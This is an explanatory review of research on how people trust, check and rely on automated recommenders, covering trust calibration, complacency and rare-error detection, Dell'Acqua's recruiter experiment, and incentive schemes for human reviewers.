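In the 2025 experiment, trust stayed flat in both groups, even though feedback should have made learning much easier. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become no better than chance. Their accuracy also depended more strongly on the aid's reliability, as we would expect if they followed it more often throughout. First impressions seem to have affected both trust and behaviour. The statistical test may overstate the certainty of the difference in trust, because it appears to treat repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

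These flat ratings are hard to reconcile with the ship experiments, where students also got feedback but changed their estimates. The different questions may explain this. After every case, the students had to predict whether the aid's next answer would be right, which drew attention to its record. Holland and Neyedli asked people every ten images how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system", and people can presumably notice a run of errors without revising a general attitude. The ship aid's reliability also changed by up to 60 points at once, while the colour aid's changed by only 10.

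### Stated and experienced reliability

Organisations often introduce a recommender with an accuracy figure. A Bayesian learner would treat the figure as prior experience, weighted by its credibility. Suppose the claim is 90 percent and the truth is 75 percent. If the claim counts as much as 10 cases, 40 cases of real experience bring the estimate down to 78 percent. If it counts as much as 100 cases, the estimate after the same 40 cases is still 86 percent.

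Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information*, tested what happens when people are given the wrong reliability figure for an aid. They told people that the aid was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable, though the true figure was always 75 percent, and had them use it over two days in one experiment and four in another. At first, people expected the reliability they had been told. After the first day, those who had been told 90 percent gave estimates no different from the true figure, but those who had been told 60 percent continued to underestimate the aid until the end.

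The simple Bayesian account does not predict this asymmetry, because experience should correct a claim that is 15 points too low about as well as one that is 15 points too high. A general tendency to underestimate automation, which several other studies have found, might explain the asymmetry, since it would help people correct an inflated claim but hinder them in correcting a low one.

The groups differed little in how they used the aid, despite these differences in belief. A wrong reliability figure may therefore harm people's decisions less than their opinions, at least when they then use the system for days. Someone who consults a recommender once has only the figure to judge it by.

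Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments and found that lay people's trust in a machine learning model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that observed accuracy could change the effect of stated accuracy. They measured trust with ratings and by how often people revised their own predictions to match the model's. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and later work, reporting that observed accuracy often outweighs stated accuracy, although early information can anchor people's later views.

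Ventura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 418 people in the UK each assessed an AI's predictions about 15 images of skin lesions. Participants saw one of five introductions to the system. One introduction showed that small changes to an image, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly alter the prediction. Only this warning reliably affected calibration, and only in people's ratings of individual predictions. The set of images a person happened to see explained much more of the variation than the introduction did.

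Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so this result may not be the further evidence it seems to be that people learn more from experience than from description. Participants saw the AI's score for each lesion, a score for how dependable the prediction was, and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. They may have been reacting to how convincing this information looked. Not seeing the correct diagnoses could also explain why their calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

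Telling people a system's false alarm rate can raise their trust in it, even when the rate is high. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew the false alarm rate of a target-recognition system trusted it more than people who didn't, and trust was no lower when the rate was high. The versions with high and low rates had the same overall reliability, so equal trust may have been reasonable, but an organisation can't assume that publishing an error rate will make its users more cautious.

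### How well do trust ratings predict behaviour?

Trust ratings are a weak predictor of who will follow a recommender. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations between people's trust in automation and how often they used it or followed its advice. The average was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −0.23 in Lee and Moray's experiment to 0.71 in another study, but these extremes are unreliable because the studies had only 18 and six participants, respectively.

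Noisy measurement weakens observed correlations, but it is unlikely to explain one this low. If 30 percent of the variation in each measure were noise, the underlying correlation would still be only about 0.21. The correlation may be low partly because researchers mean different things by trust. Patton cites a review that found more than 30 ways of measuring it, and *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that trust scales can measure two different things.

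Trust can affect behaviour even when the correlation between the two across people is low. One person may rate their trust at 70 while another with the same attitude rates it at 50, and both may follow the recommender more on days when their own trust is higher. Comparing different people would hide that pattern. In the experiments Patton reviewed, trust and use generally rose together when reliability rose.

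*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later published review, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Holland and colleagues observed the reverse, but their result looks like the exception. The review's finding suggests that when an organisation makes its recommender more reliable, people's use of it will rise less than their trust ratings.

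The same gap may appear when a recommender gets worse, which is more worrying. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* reviews six studies of AI advice, and only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Trust fell modestly after the errors, and reliance fell even less. In another study, describing a decision as risky affected people's stated trust more than their reliance on the advice. Two studies can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to treat a drop in trust scores as proof that people have stopped accepting bad advice.

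People's self-confidence accounts for some of the gap. In one of Patton's own experiments, a simulated warehouse task, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in doing the task without it. People may therefore overrule a recommender they rate highly because they rate their own judgement higher, or follow one they distrust because they feel they would do even worse alone.

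## Are a recommender's errors harder to catch when they are rare?

People often catch a smaller share of a system's errors when it makes few of them, especially if they have other work to do. But the evidence for this is more mixed than is often assumed, and a lower detection rate doesn't mean that more errors get through. A recommender that is right 99 percent of the time makes so few errors that people can miss most of them and still let through fewer than they would with a less reliable recommender.

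### Three ways to miss a rare error

People may miss rare errors because of complacency or automation bias, two proposed causes of overreliance. They may also search for an error and still overlook it because errors are uncommon. In research on visual search, psychologists call this pattern the prevalence effect. People who inspect images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. They tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

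The three can occur together, but they should respond to different changes.

| Cause | What the person does | What should reduce the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checks less and works on something else | Taking away the other tasks |
| Prevalence effect | Looks, but stops early or wants stronger evidence | Making errors more common |
| Automation bias | Accepts the advice in place of a search | Withholding the advice |

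An experiment could separate them by varying how often the recommender errs, whether people have a second task, and whether they see the advice at all. Researchers have usually varied only one or two of these at a time.

A lower detection rate can also be a sensible response to rare errors, so it doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose someone has a d′ of 1.5, and accepting a wrong recommendation is 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one. By the signal detection model, this person should catch about 81 percent of errors if the recommender is wrong 10 percent of the time, but only 24 percent if it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Catching more of the rare errors would mean rejecting too many good recommendations.

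### The founding experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people in total and reported what they called the first evidence that complacency affects performance (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 people.

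Participants in this flight simulation kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every 10-minute block. The routine corrected most of them, and participants had 10 seconds to notice and correct each one it missed. In one group, the routine consistently corrected 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) for half of the participants and 9 of 16 (56.25 percent) for the rest. In the other group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

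From the fifth block on, the group with changing reliability caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Both groups had detected malfunctions about equally well when they did all the monitoring themselves. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

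The experiment showed that an unchanging system led people to monitor less well than a changing one with the same average reliability. Later papers cite it as evidence that highly reliable systems make people complacent, but the rarity of errors can't explain the difference between the groups, because both faced an average of 4.5 missed malfunctions per block. Within the constant group, people with the 87.5 percent routine did not differ significantly from those with the 56 percent one, which surprised the researchers. With only about six people at each level, however, the experiment could have missed all but a very large difference.

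In the other experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. This fits complacency better than the prevalence effect, which should persist when people have nothing else to do. But in the multitask experiment, the constant group did no better at tracking or fuel management than the other group, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges brought no measurable gain elsewhere. The researchers had also told participants to focus on those two tasks because the monitoring was automated, so participants may have neglected the gauges partly because they were following instructions.

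The better routine still left fewer malfunctions uncorrected. It fixed 14 of 16 on its own. To match that, a person with the poorer routine would have had to catch five of the seven malfunctions that routine missed, and people in the constant group caught far fewer.

### Systems that almost never fail

A routine that fails twice in ten minutes is too unreliable to represent an aircraft system well. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) used more realistic conditions. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure over three sessions.

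People monitored much less effectively at realistic levels of reliability. As reliability rose, trust increased and monitoring got worse. People also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system and when the displays demanded more thought. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), apparently an earlier account of the same studies, adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often were worse monitors overall.

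These results show a difference between levels of reliability, which the founding experiment did not. The decline with experience is the more worrying result, since people in real jobs use a system for years. It may happen because people learn that checking rarely finds an error, or because they tire of a dull task. In either case, people learn little about what a failure looks like from practice on a system that works.

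Failures this rare are also hard to study, because each participant sees only one or two of them. If 30 people each face a single failure and half of them catch it, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The first failure also comes as a surprise, so an experiment with one failure per person can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of rarity.

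### Wrong advice after a run of correct advice

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people who had to decide whether to accept an automated diagnosis, which is a different task from watching gauges. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, 42 of them saw an automated diagnosis, and the other 14 had to work out the cause themselves. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis, which for most faults meant opening two to four readings.

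The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed that fault correctly.

The advice clearly did harm on this fault, which points to automation bias. The comparison can't rule out that the rarity of the aid's errors also contributed, because the two groups had different tasks. Students without the aid had to find a cause every time, while aided students were looking for a mistake the aid had not yet made.

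Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had struck them as odd. Those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were "looking-but-not-seeing", going through the steps of a check without taking in what it showed.

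The researchers tested this idea with another 88 students. The aid failed at the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, and half the students had already seen it fail once at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked the student what the readings had been. This table shows how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

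| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Six of these 11 students had not finished checking. The other five had opened every necessary reading, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. In this task, then, students who followed the aid against the evidence had mostly failed to take in that evidence, rather than weighing it and choosing the advice.

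Among students who had never seen the aid fail, half as many accepted its wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones as after 5, although the difference was not significant. This result does not support the idea that a long run of correct advice makes the next error harder to catch. Having seen the aid fail mattered more. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. The evidence is modest because it rests on 11 mistakes, but it agrees with an earlier study from the same laboratory.

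All the students had heard that the aid could be wrong, so those who saw the early failure must have learned something from it that they had not learned from the warning. In the longer sessions, they checked 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the gap persisted while their trust in the aid slowly recovered.

A run of 20 correct diagnoses is still very short, since a doctor may accept hundreds of good recommendations before getting a bad one. The experiment can't show how doctors respond to an error after a run that long.

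### More automation is not the same as more reliable automation

Discussions of rare errors often cite the lumberjack effect, the finding that the higher the degree of automation, the more performance suffers when the system fails. The degree of automation is how much of the work a system does. A system can gather information, analyse it, recommend an action or carry the action out. One that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than one that only names the disease, even if both are right equally often.

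The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance after it broke down (−0.34, in the nine experiments that measured this). It also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). These drawbacks seemed most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to recommending actions, as most recommenders do.

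Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, argue that the evidence for this trade-off is weak for complex work. They did not find it when they tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study's simulation, measures and results limit what it can prove. Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result.

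Most experiments supporting the lumberjack effect used simplified tasks, and experienced operators may have ways of staying informed that students lack. But one simulator study that found no effect doesn't show that none exists, particularly if the failures it tested were not the kind that should reveal the effect.

The dispute has little bearing on whether rare errors are harder to catch. In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves, so they didn't have to notice that a plausible recommendation was wrong. Students in the life-support experiment did have to notice, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to how many accepted the wrong diagnosis. The share was 43 percent when the aid only gave a diagnosis, 50 percent when it also listed the repairs, and 36 percent when it carried out the repairs once the student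 agreed.

### When checking is the whole job

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. A recommender proposed one of the two, and it was reliable on 65 percent of missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. The researchers counted the recommender as unreliable on a mission if it used wrong information, even when it proposed the better vehicle.

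People trusted the 90 percent recommender more, rating it 3.14 on a five-point scale compared with 2.30 for the other. They also decided faster with it. But they were not significantly worse at rejecting its wrong proposals (p = 0.11).

That average covers two displays, one of which showed more of the recommender's calculations. With the fuller display, people rejected 76 percent of wrong proposals from the less reliable recommender and 65 percent from the more reliable one, a significant difference (p = 0.02, apparently from a one-sided test). With the simpler display, there was no difference. The interaction between display and reliability was also not significant (p = 0.12), so these results don't establish that the effect of reliability depends on the display.

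The overall result is also only weak evidence that rarity has no effect. People with the 90 percent recommender saw at most 12 wrong proposals each, so each person's rejection rate was very imprecise. The observed difference was in the expected direction.

Still, any effect was smaller than the work on monitoring would suggest, and several features of the design could explain why. On every mission, participants had to state whether the recommender's information was accurate, which is hard to do without checking it, and they learned afterward whether the recommender had been right. They also had no second task to draw their attention away, and the founding experiment found no effect of reliability when monitoring was the only task. A doctor who uses a recommender while patients are waiting has other demands on their attention.

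### How many errors get through

Arguments about rare errors often confuse the share of errors that people miss with the number they miss. The number depends on both the error rate and the detection rate:

**missed errors per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

Suppose a recommender is wrong in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors. In 1,000 cases there are 100 errors, and reviewers miss 20. The developer then cuts the error rate to 1 percent, and reviewers become less watchful and catch only 40 percent. There are now 10 errors, and reviewers miss 6. They are three times as likely to miss any given error, but the number they miss has fallen by 70 percent.

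In this example, even if people stopped checking altogether, only 10 errors would get through, half as many as before. Reduced checking could more easily cancel out a smaller improvement, or an improvement to a recommender that people had been checking very well. The table starts from a 10 percent error rate and shows how many errors people would have to catch after each improvement to keep the number of missed errors from rising.

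| New error rate | Detection needed if people used to catch 80% | Detection needed if people used to catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 75% | 94% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% |
| 3% | 33% | 83% |
| 2% | 0% | 75% |
| 1% | 0% | 50% |

The teams best at catching errors can therefore lose the most when errors become rarer. Suppose the recommender's errors fall from 100 to 10 per 1,000 cases, and the share the team catches falls from 95 to 40 percent. The team then misses 6 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 5.

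In the experiments, people made fewer mistakes overall with the more reliable system. If every unreliable mission in the vehicle study had produced a wrong proposal, people with the fuller display would have accepted about 84 wrong proposals per 1,000 missions from the recommender that was 65 percent reliable and 35 from the one that was 90 percent reliable. In the first life-support experiment, students without an aid misdiagnosed about 9 percent of the 18 ordinary faults. Including the one fault that the aid got wrong, they made about 1.7 mistakes each over 19 faults. Students with the aid made about 0.4 each, nearly all on the fault that the aid got wrong.

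When some errors do more harm than others, total harm can rise even though people miss fewer errors. Developers may find it easiest to remove frequent, minor errors, which may leave the serious ones. Suppose that 2 of the original 100 errors each cause 100 units of harm and the other 98 cause 1 unit each. The improved recommender makes 10 errors, including the same 2 serious ones. If people catch serious and minor errors at the same rate, and that rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, the harm from missed errors rises from about 60 to about 125 units per 1,000 cases. The number of missed errors still falls from 20 to 6, so an organisation that only counted them would believe that it had become safer.

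The calculation also assumes that the number of cases stays the same. An organisation that trusts its improved recommender may use it on many more cases. At five times the volume, missed errors would rise from 6 to 30, which is more than the original 20. Some of the extra cases, though, might have gone worse without the recommender.

Errors can also occur together. A hospital whose recommender makes 10 scattered errors in 1,000 cases may catch some of them and cope with the rest. If a faulty data feed causes all 10 in one afternoon, staff who notice the first few can stop using the system and prevent the others, but staff who have stopped paying attention may accept all 10. Either outcome is possible on a given day, even if staff catch 40 percent of errors on average.

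## Can a more reliable recommender make the team's decisions worse?

In theory, a more reliable recommender can make a team's decisions worse. If people check much less because the recommender is usually right, they may let through more errors than the improvement removed. Several researchers have built models in which this happens. In a well-known experiment often cited as proof, however, recruiters with the better AI made about as many correct decisions as those with the worse one, and most of their mistakes seem to have come from overruling good advice.

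### A model of effort

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, models a recruiter who has to accept or reject a candidate, who is either good or bad. A machine gives a signal (s) between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to get higher signals. The signal's precision is a. At a = 1 it carries no information, and as a grows it approaches certainty. If good and bad candidates are equally common, then after seeing the signal:

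**probability that the candidate is good = s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))**

The recruiter can decide on that basis or pay a cost (C) to examine the candidate, which always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so examining is worth 1 − C. The recruiter examines a candidate only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2, they skip the examination when the signal makes them at least 80 percent sure either way, and they err when that signal is wrong. At that cost, the share of wrong decisions is 1 / (1 + k)^a, where k = 4^(1/(a−1)).

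| Precision (a) | Machine alone | Candidates examined | Team accuracy | Team accuracy minus cost of effort | Team accuracy if examining is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 80.0 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 84.0 | 87.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 91.1 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.96% | 99.9 | 99.9% |

Team accuracy falls at first because the recruiter stops examining candidates they would have judged perfectly. It reaches a low of about 95.6 percent, then rises as the machine improves. At a = 2, the recruiter loses 4 points of accuracy but skips 40 percent of examinations, saving effort worth 8 points to them. When effort is counted along with accuracy, the recruiter is better off with each more precise machine in the table.

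The fall also depends on examination being extremely accurate. In the last column, examining is right 85 percent of the time and costs 0.05, so the recruiter still stops examining at 80 percent certainty. The fall nearly disappears because the judgement the recruiter gives up is much less accurate. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect examination is a simplification and expects that, without it, the curve would be J-shaped, with a smaller fall before the rise.

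The same assumption leads to a theorem that distrusting the machine never lowers accuracy. As Dell'Acqua notes, the model leaves out people whose overconfidence leads them to overrule a more accurate machine.

A more reliable AI can also do harm when people are far from perfect. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. Suppose a worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and cannot check the AI's work. By hand, they succeed 75 percent of the time, and after subtracting 2 for the work, their expected net gain is 2.5. They gain more by delegating once the AI is right more than about 61 percent of the time. When they switch at that point, the success rate drops from 75 to about 61 percent, and it does not recover until the AI reaches 75 percent.

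The worker in this example is perfectly rational, but the employer bears much of the loss from the extra failures. In both models, a better AI does harm only when people stop working on cases they would have judged more accurately than the AI.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform and asked each to review 44 job applications. They had to pick candidates for interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each decision had a known right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

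Dell’Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a weaker AI (right about 75 percent of the time), a stronger AI (about 85 percent) or a perfect one, and told them how accurate their AI was. All recruiters judged the first four applications alone, and those with an AI used it from the fifth. After each of the first 12 decisions, they learned whether they had been right. The main analysis covers the other 32 decisions by the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

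The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
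| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The main claim is that recruiters did better with the weaker AI than with the stronger one. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The claim is based instead on a score that gives a decision made with extreme confidence 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The difference in that score was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with extra controls). If recruiters were about equally confident when right and when wrong, one more correct decision in 100 would raise the average score by about 0.07. The gap was 0.21, so most of it would reflect how confident the recruiters were.

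The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't fit the idea that a good AI makes people less attentive. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and clicked on about as much information. The weaker AI made recruiters take 50% longer than they would have alone. The effort model can't explain this, because it only allows an AI to reduce effort. Perhaps recruiters spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the AI. Clicks, the study's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two AIs.

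The weaker AI's advantage seemed to depend on the recruiter's experience. Recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience were correct in about 76 percent of decisions with the weaker AI and 74 percent with the stronger one. For the others, the figures were about 70 and 72 percent. Dell'Acqua concludes that the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters because they thought more independently, which also made them work less well with the perfect AI. This is plausible, but the less experienced group included only 49 of the recruiters analysed, spread over four conditions, and Dell'Acqua reports no test of whether the effects differed between the groups.

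The tables don't support another claim in the abstract, that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved. The weaker AI's estimated benefit was 3.3 percentage points in the first half of the main task and 3.1 in the second.

### What recruiters lost by overruling the AI

In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) calculated the accuracy figures of 72.3, 75.4 and 74.4 percent from Dell'Acqua's regression table, and they are consistent with it. He also pointed out a larger effect in the same data. Recruiters with the stronger AI would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had simply copied it, so their own contribution lowered their accuracy by more than ten points. Intervening made no difference to the accuracy of recruiters with the weaker AI. Collins writes at one point that this second group would have scored 85 percent by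 doing nothing, but their AI was right only 75 percent of the time. Even with a perfect AI, recruiters got 15 percent of decisions wrong, all of them by rejecting its advice.

Using the team accuracy identity, we can calculate from accuracy and agreement that recruiters with the stronger AI followed about 78 percent of its right recommendations and 48 percent of its wrong ones. In 100 decisions, they made about 18 mistakes by rejecting right advice and 7 by accepting wrong advice. Paying too little attention and deferring to the AI could explain at most those 7.

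*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an even more harmful kind of overruling. Participants who were more concerned about how others would see them followed the AI less often. They replaced advice they knew was 85 percent accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25 percent of the time.

The same calculation suggests that users of the weaker AI followed only about 5 percent of its wrong recommendations, which is surprisingly low for people who were right 72 percent of the time alone. One possible reason is that the weaker AI made its mistakes on candidates whom people found easy to judge, so recruiters could spot those mistakes without being unusually alert. The two AIs were different algorithms, so they may have differed in which candidates they misjudged as well as in how many. The stronger was the best of those that about 400 software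 engineers had built for an earlier study, and the weaker combined two middling ones.

Collins also suggests that Dell'Acqua's descriptions of the AIs may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. Dell'Acqua told one group that its AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that its AI performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters had little other evidence of their AI's accuracy, since in eight practice cases they could expect about two errors from the weaker AI and one from the stronger. If the wording was the cause, an employer could keep the stronger AI and describe it more cautiously.

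Collins doubts the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time. There seems to be no independent replication, and *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later paper that Dell'Acqua worked on, still cites the study as a working paper. The study remains influential. Harvard's HBS AI Institute calls it foundational research, and Collins quotes a popular book, Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, which states that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, although the study's own table shows that recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better.

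### A larger test of lost effort

The strongest evidence against the recruiter result comes from a fact-checking experiment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked about 1,500 people to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could look things up, and earned money for right answers. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 70 percent of statements rated 0.7 were true.

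People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds. If that lost effort had outweighed the better information, making the AI's estimates less precise would have made people more accurate. The researchers found no sign of this, and tested it directly with another 2,000 people. Participants were right 72.3 percent of the time when they saw the AI's exact estimate, 72.5 percent when they saw only one of three broad levels, and 68.9 percent when they saw no estimate.

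As in the recruiter study, people gave the AI too little weight. Whenever the AI's predicted probability was below about 0.33 or above about 0.69, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answer. The researchers attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information.

This experiment was far larger than Dell'Acqua's, and its main predictions were confirmed in a second round. But it varied how confident one AI was from case to case, while Dell'Acqua varied how reliable the whole system was. A system that is nearly always right may make people complacent, even if an hour of statements with mixed levels of confidence would not.

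### Paying people to check

An organisation might also choose a less reliable AI because it is cheaper to get people to keep checking it. Athey, Bryan and Gans model an employer who wants a person to put effort into learning which choice is best in their 2020 theoretical paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They show that this employer is more likely to give the person the final decision, invest less in the AI's reliability, and even adopt an AI that may be biased. The paper explains why an employer might make these choices, but it doesn't measure how people respond to them.

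Reviewers have less incentive to check an AI's recommendations when the AI is more reliable. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a check at $1, each check catches 80 percent of errors, and the reviewer earns a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check raises the chance of earning the bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, the bonus must be at least $125.

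Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. They assume that people check the AI's work only because they are paid to. A doctor who cares about patients has other reasons to check, though these also seem less pressing when checks almost never find an error.

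Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment scheme based only on the accuracy of final answers, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. They propose planting errors with known answers in a small share of cases and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5 percent of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is $25, someone who catches 80 percent of the planted errors earns an average of $1 per case checked, however accurate the AI is.

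Planting errors gives reviewers more errors to find without making the AI any worse on real cases. It works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from ordinary cases and somebody corrects any planted error they miss before it does harm.

### Training a recommender for the team

There is a better argument for giving up some accuracy, and it has nothing to do with keeping people alert. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, start from the fact that a recommender's accuracy matters only where people use its advice. In their model, a person accepts a recommendation when the AI is confident enough and otherwise solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving a case costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability h when solving a case alone, they accept whenever:

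**AI's confidence ≥ h − λ / (1 + β)**

If the person never errs, λ is 0.5, and β is 1, the threshold is 75 percent. We can compare two hypothetical recommenders over 100 cases.

| | Confident cases | Right among these | Uncertain cases | Right among these | Overall accuracy | Team payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 60 | 57 | 40 | 28 | 85% | 57 − 3 + 20 = 74 |
| Recommender B | 70 | 68 | 30 | 14 | 82% | 68 − 2 + 15 = 81 |

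Recommender B is less accurate than A overall, but the team makes better decisions with B because it is more accurate on the cases where people rely on it. Its extra mistakes fall on cases that the person will solve anyway.

Bansal and colleagues took models trained in the usual way for accuracy and trained them further to maximise the team's expected payoff, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, on lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected payoff rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the actual payoff from the decisions fell in all eight comparisons on real data. For deaths in hospital, for example, a simple model's expected payoff rose from 0.69 to 0.76 while its actual payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and could not remove it with a more exhaustive search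 for the best model.

The idea therefore remains more convincing than the results. The researchers also simulated the person, so they don't know whether real people would accept and reject advice the same way. Gains shrank on most datasets as the penalty for mistakes grew, because the person then solved more cases alone. The researchers warn that accepting every confident recommendation without thought could be dangerous in real use.

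### When could lower reliability be justified?

Deliberately making a recommender less reliable could improve the team's decisions only if people then caught a much larger share of its errors. Suppose a recommender is right 95 percent of the time, and people accept 97 percent of its right recommendations and catch 40 percent of its errors. Team accuracy is 94.2 percent. If the developer lowers the recommender's reliability to 90 percent, people have to catch about 69 percent of its errors to keep the same accuracy. If they also become more suspicious and accept only 95 percent of its right recommendations, they have to catch about 87 percent.

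This could work only if people were good at the task and were neglecting it mainly because the recommender is so reliable. The recruiters met neither condition. On their own, they were less accurate than either imperfect AI, and with the stronger AI they worked about as hard as people who had no AI.

Rodriguez (2023), in *“Good Enough” Agents*, makes a broader case for imperfect systems. In two studies with more than 500 participants each, explanations and control over a recommender led people to trust it too much, and lower reliability reduced this excessive trust. But reducing excessive trust is not enough to improve decisions, since people would also stop trusting a useless recommender.

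*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows in a model that more AI assistance can lower productivity when people's skills depend on how they work. An organisation might accept some errors now to keep its staff able to take over later. It could also have them handle some cases without the AI, which would give them practice without bad advice.

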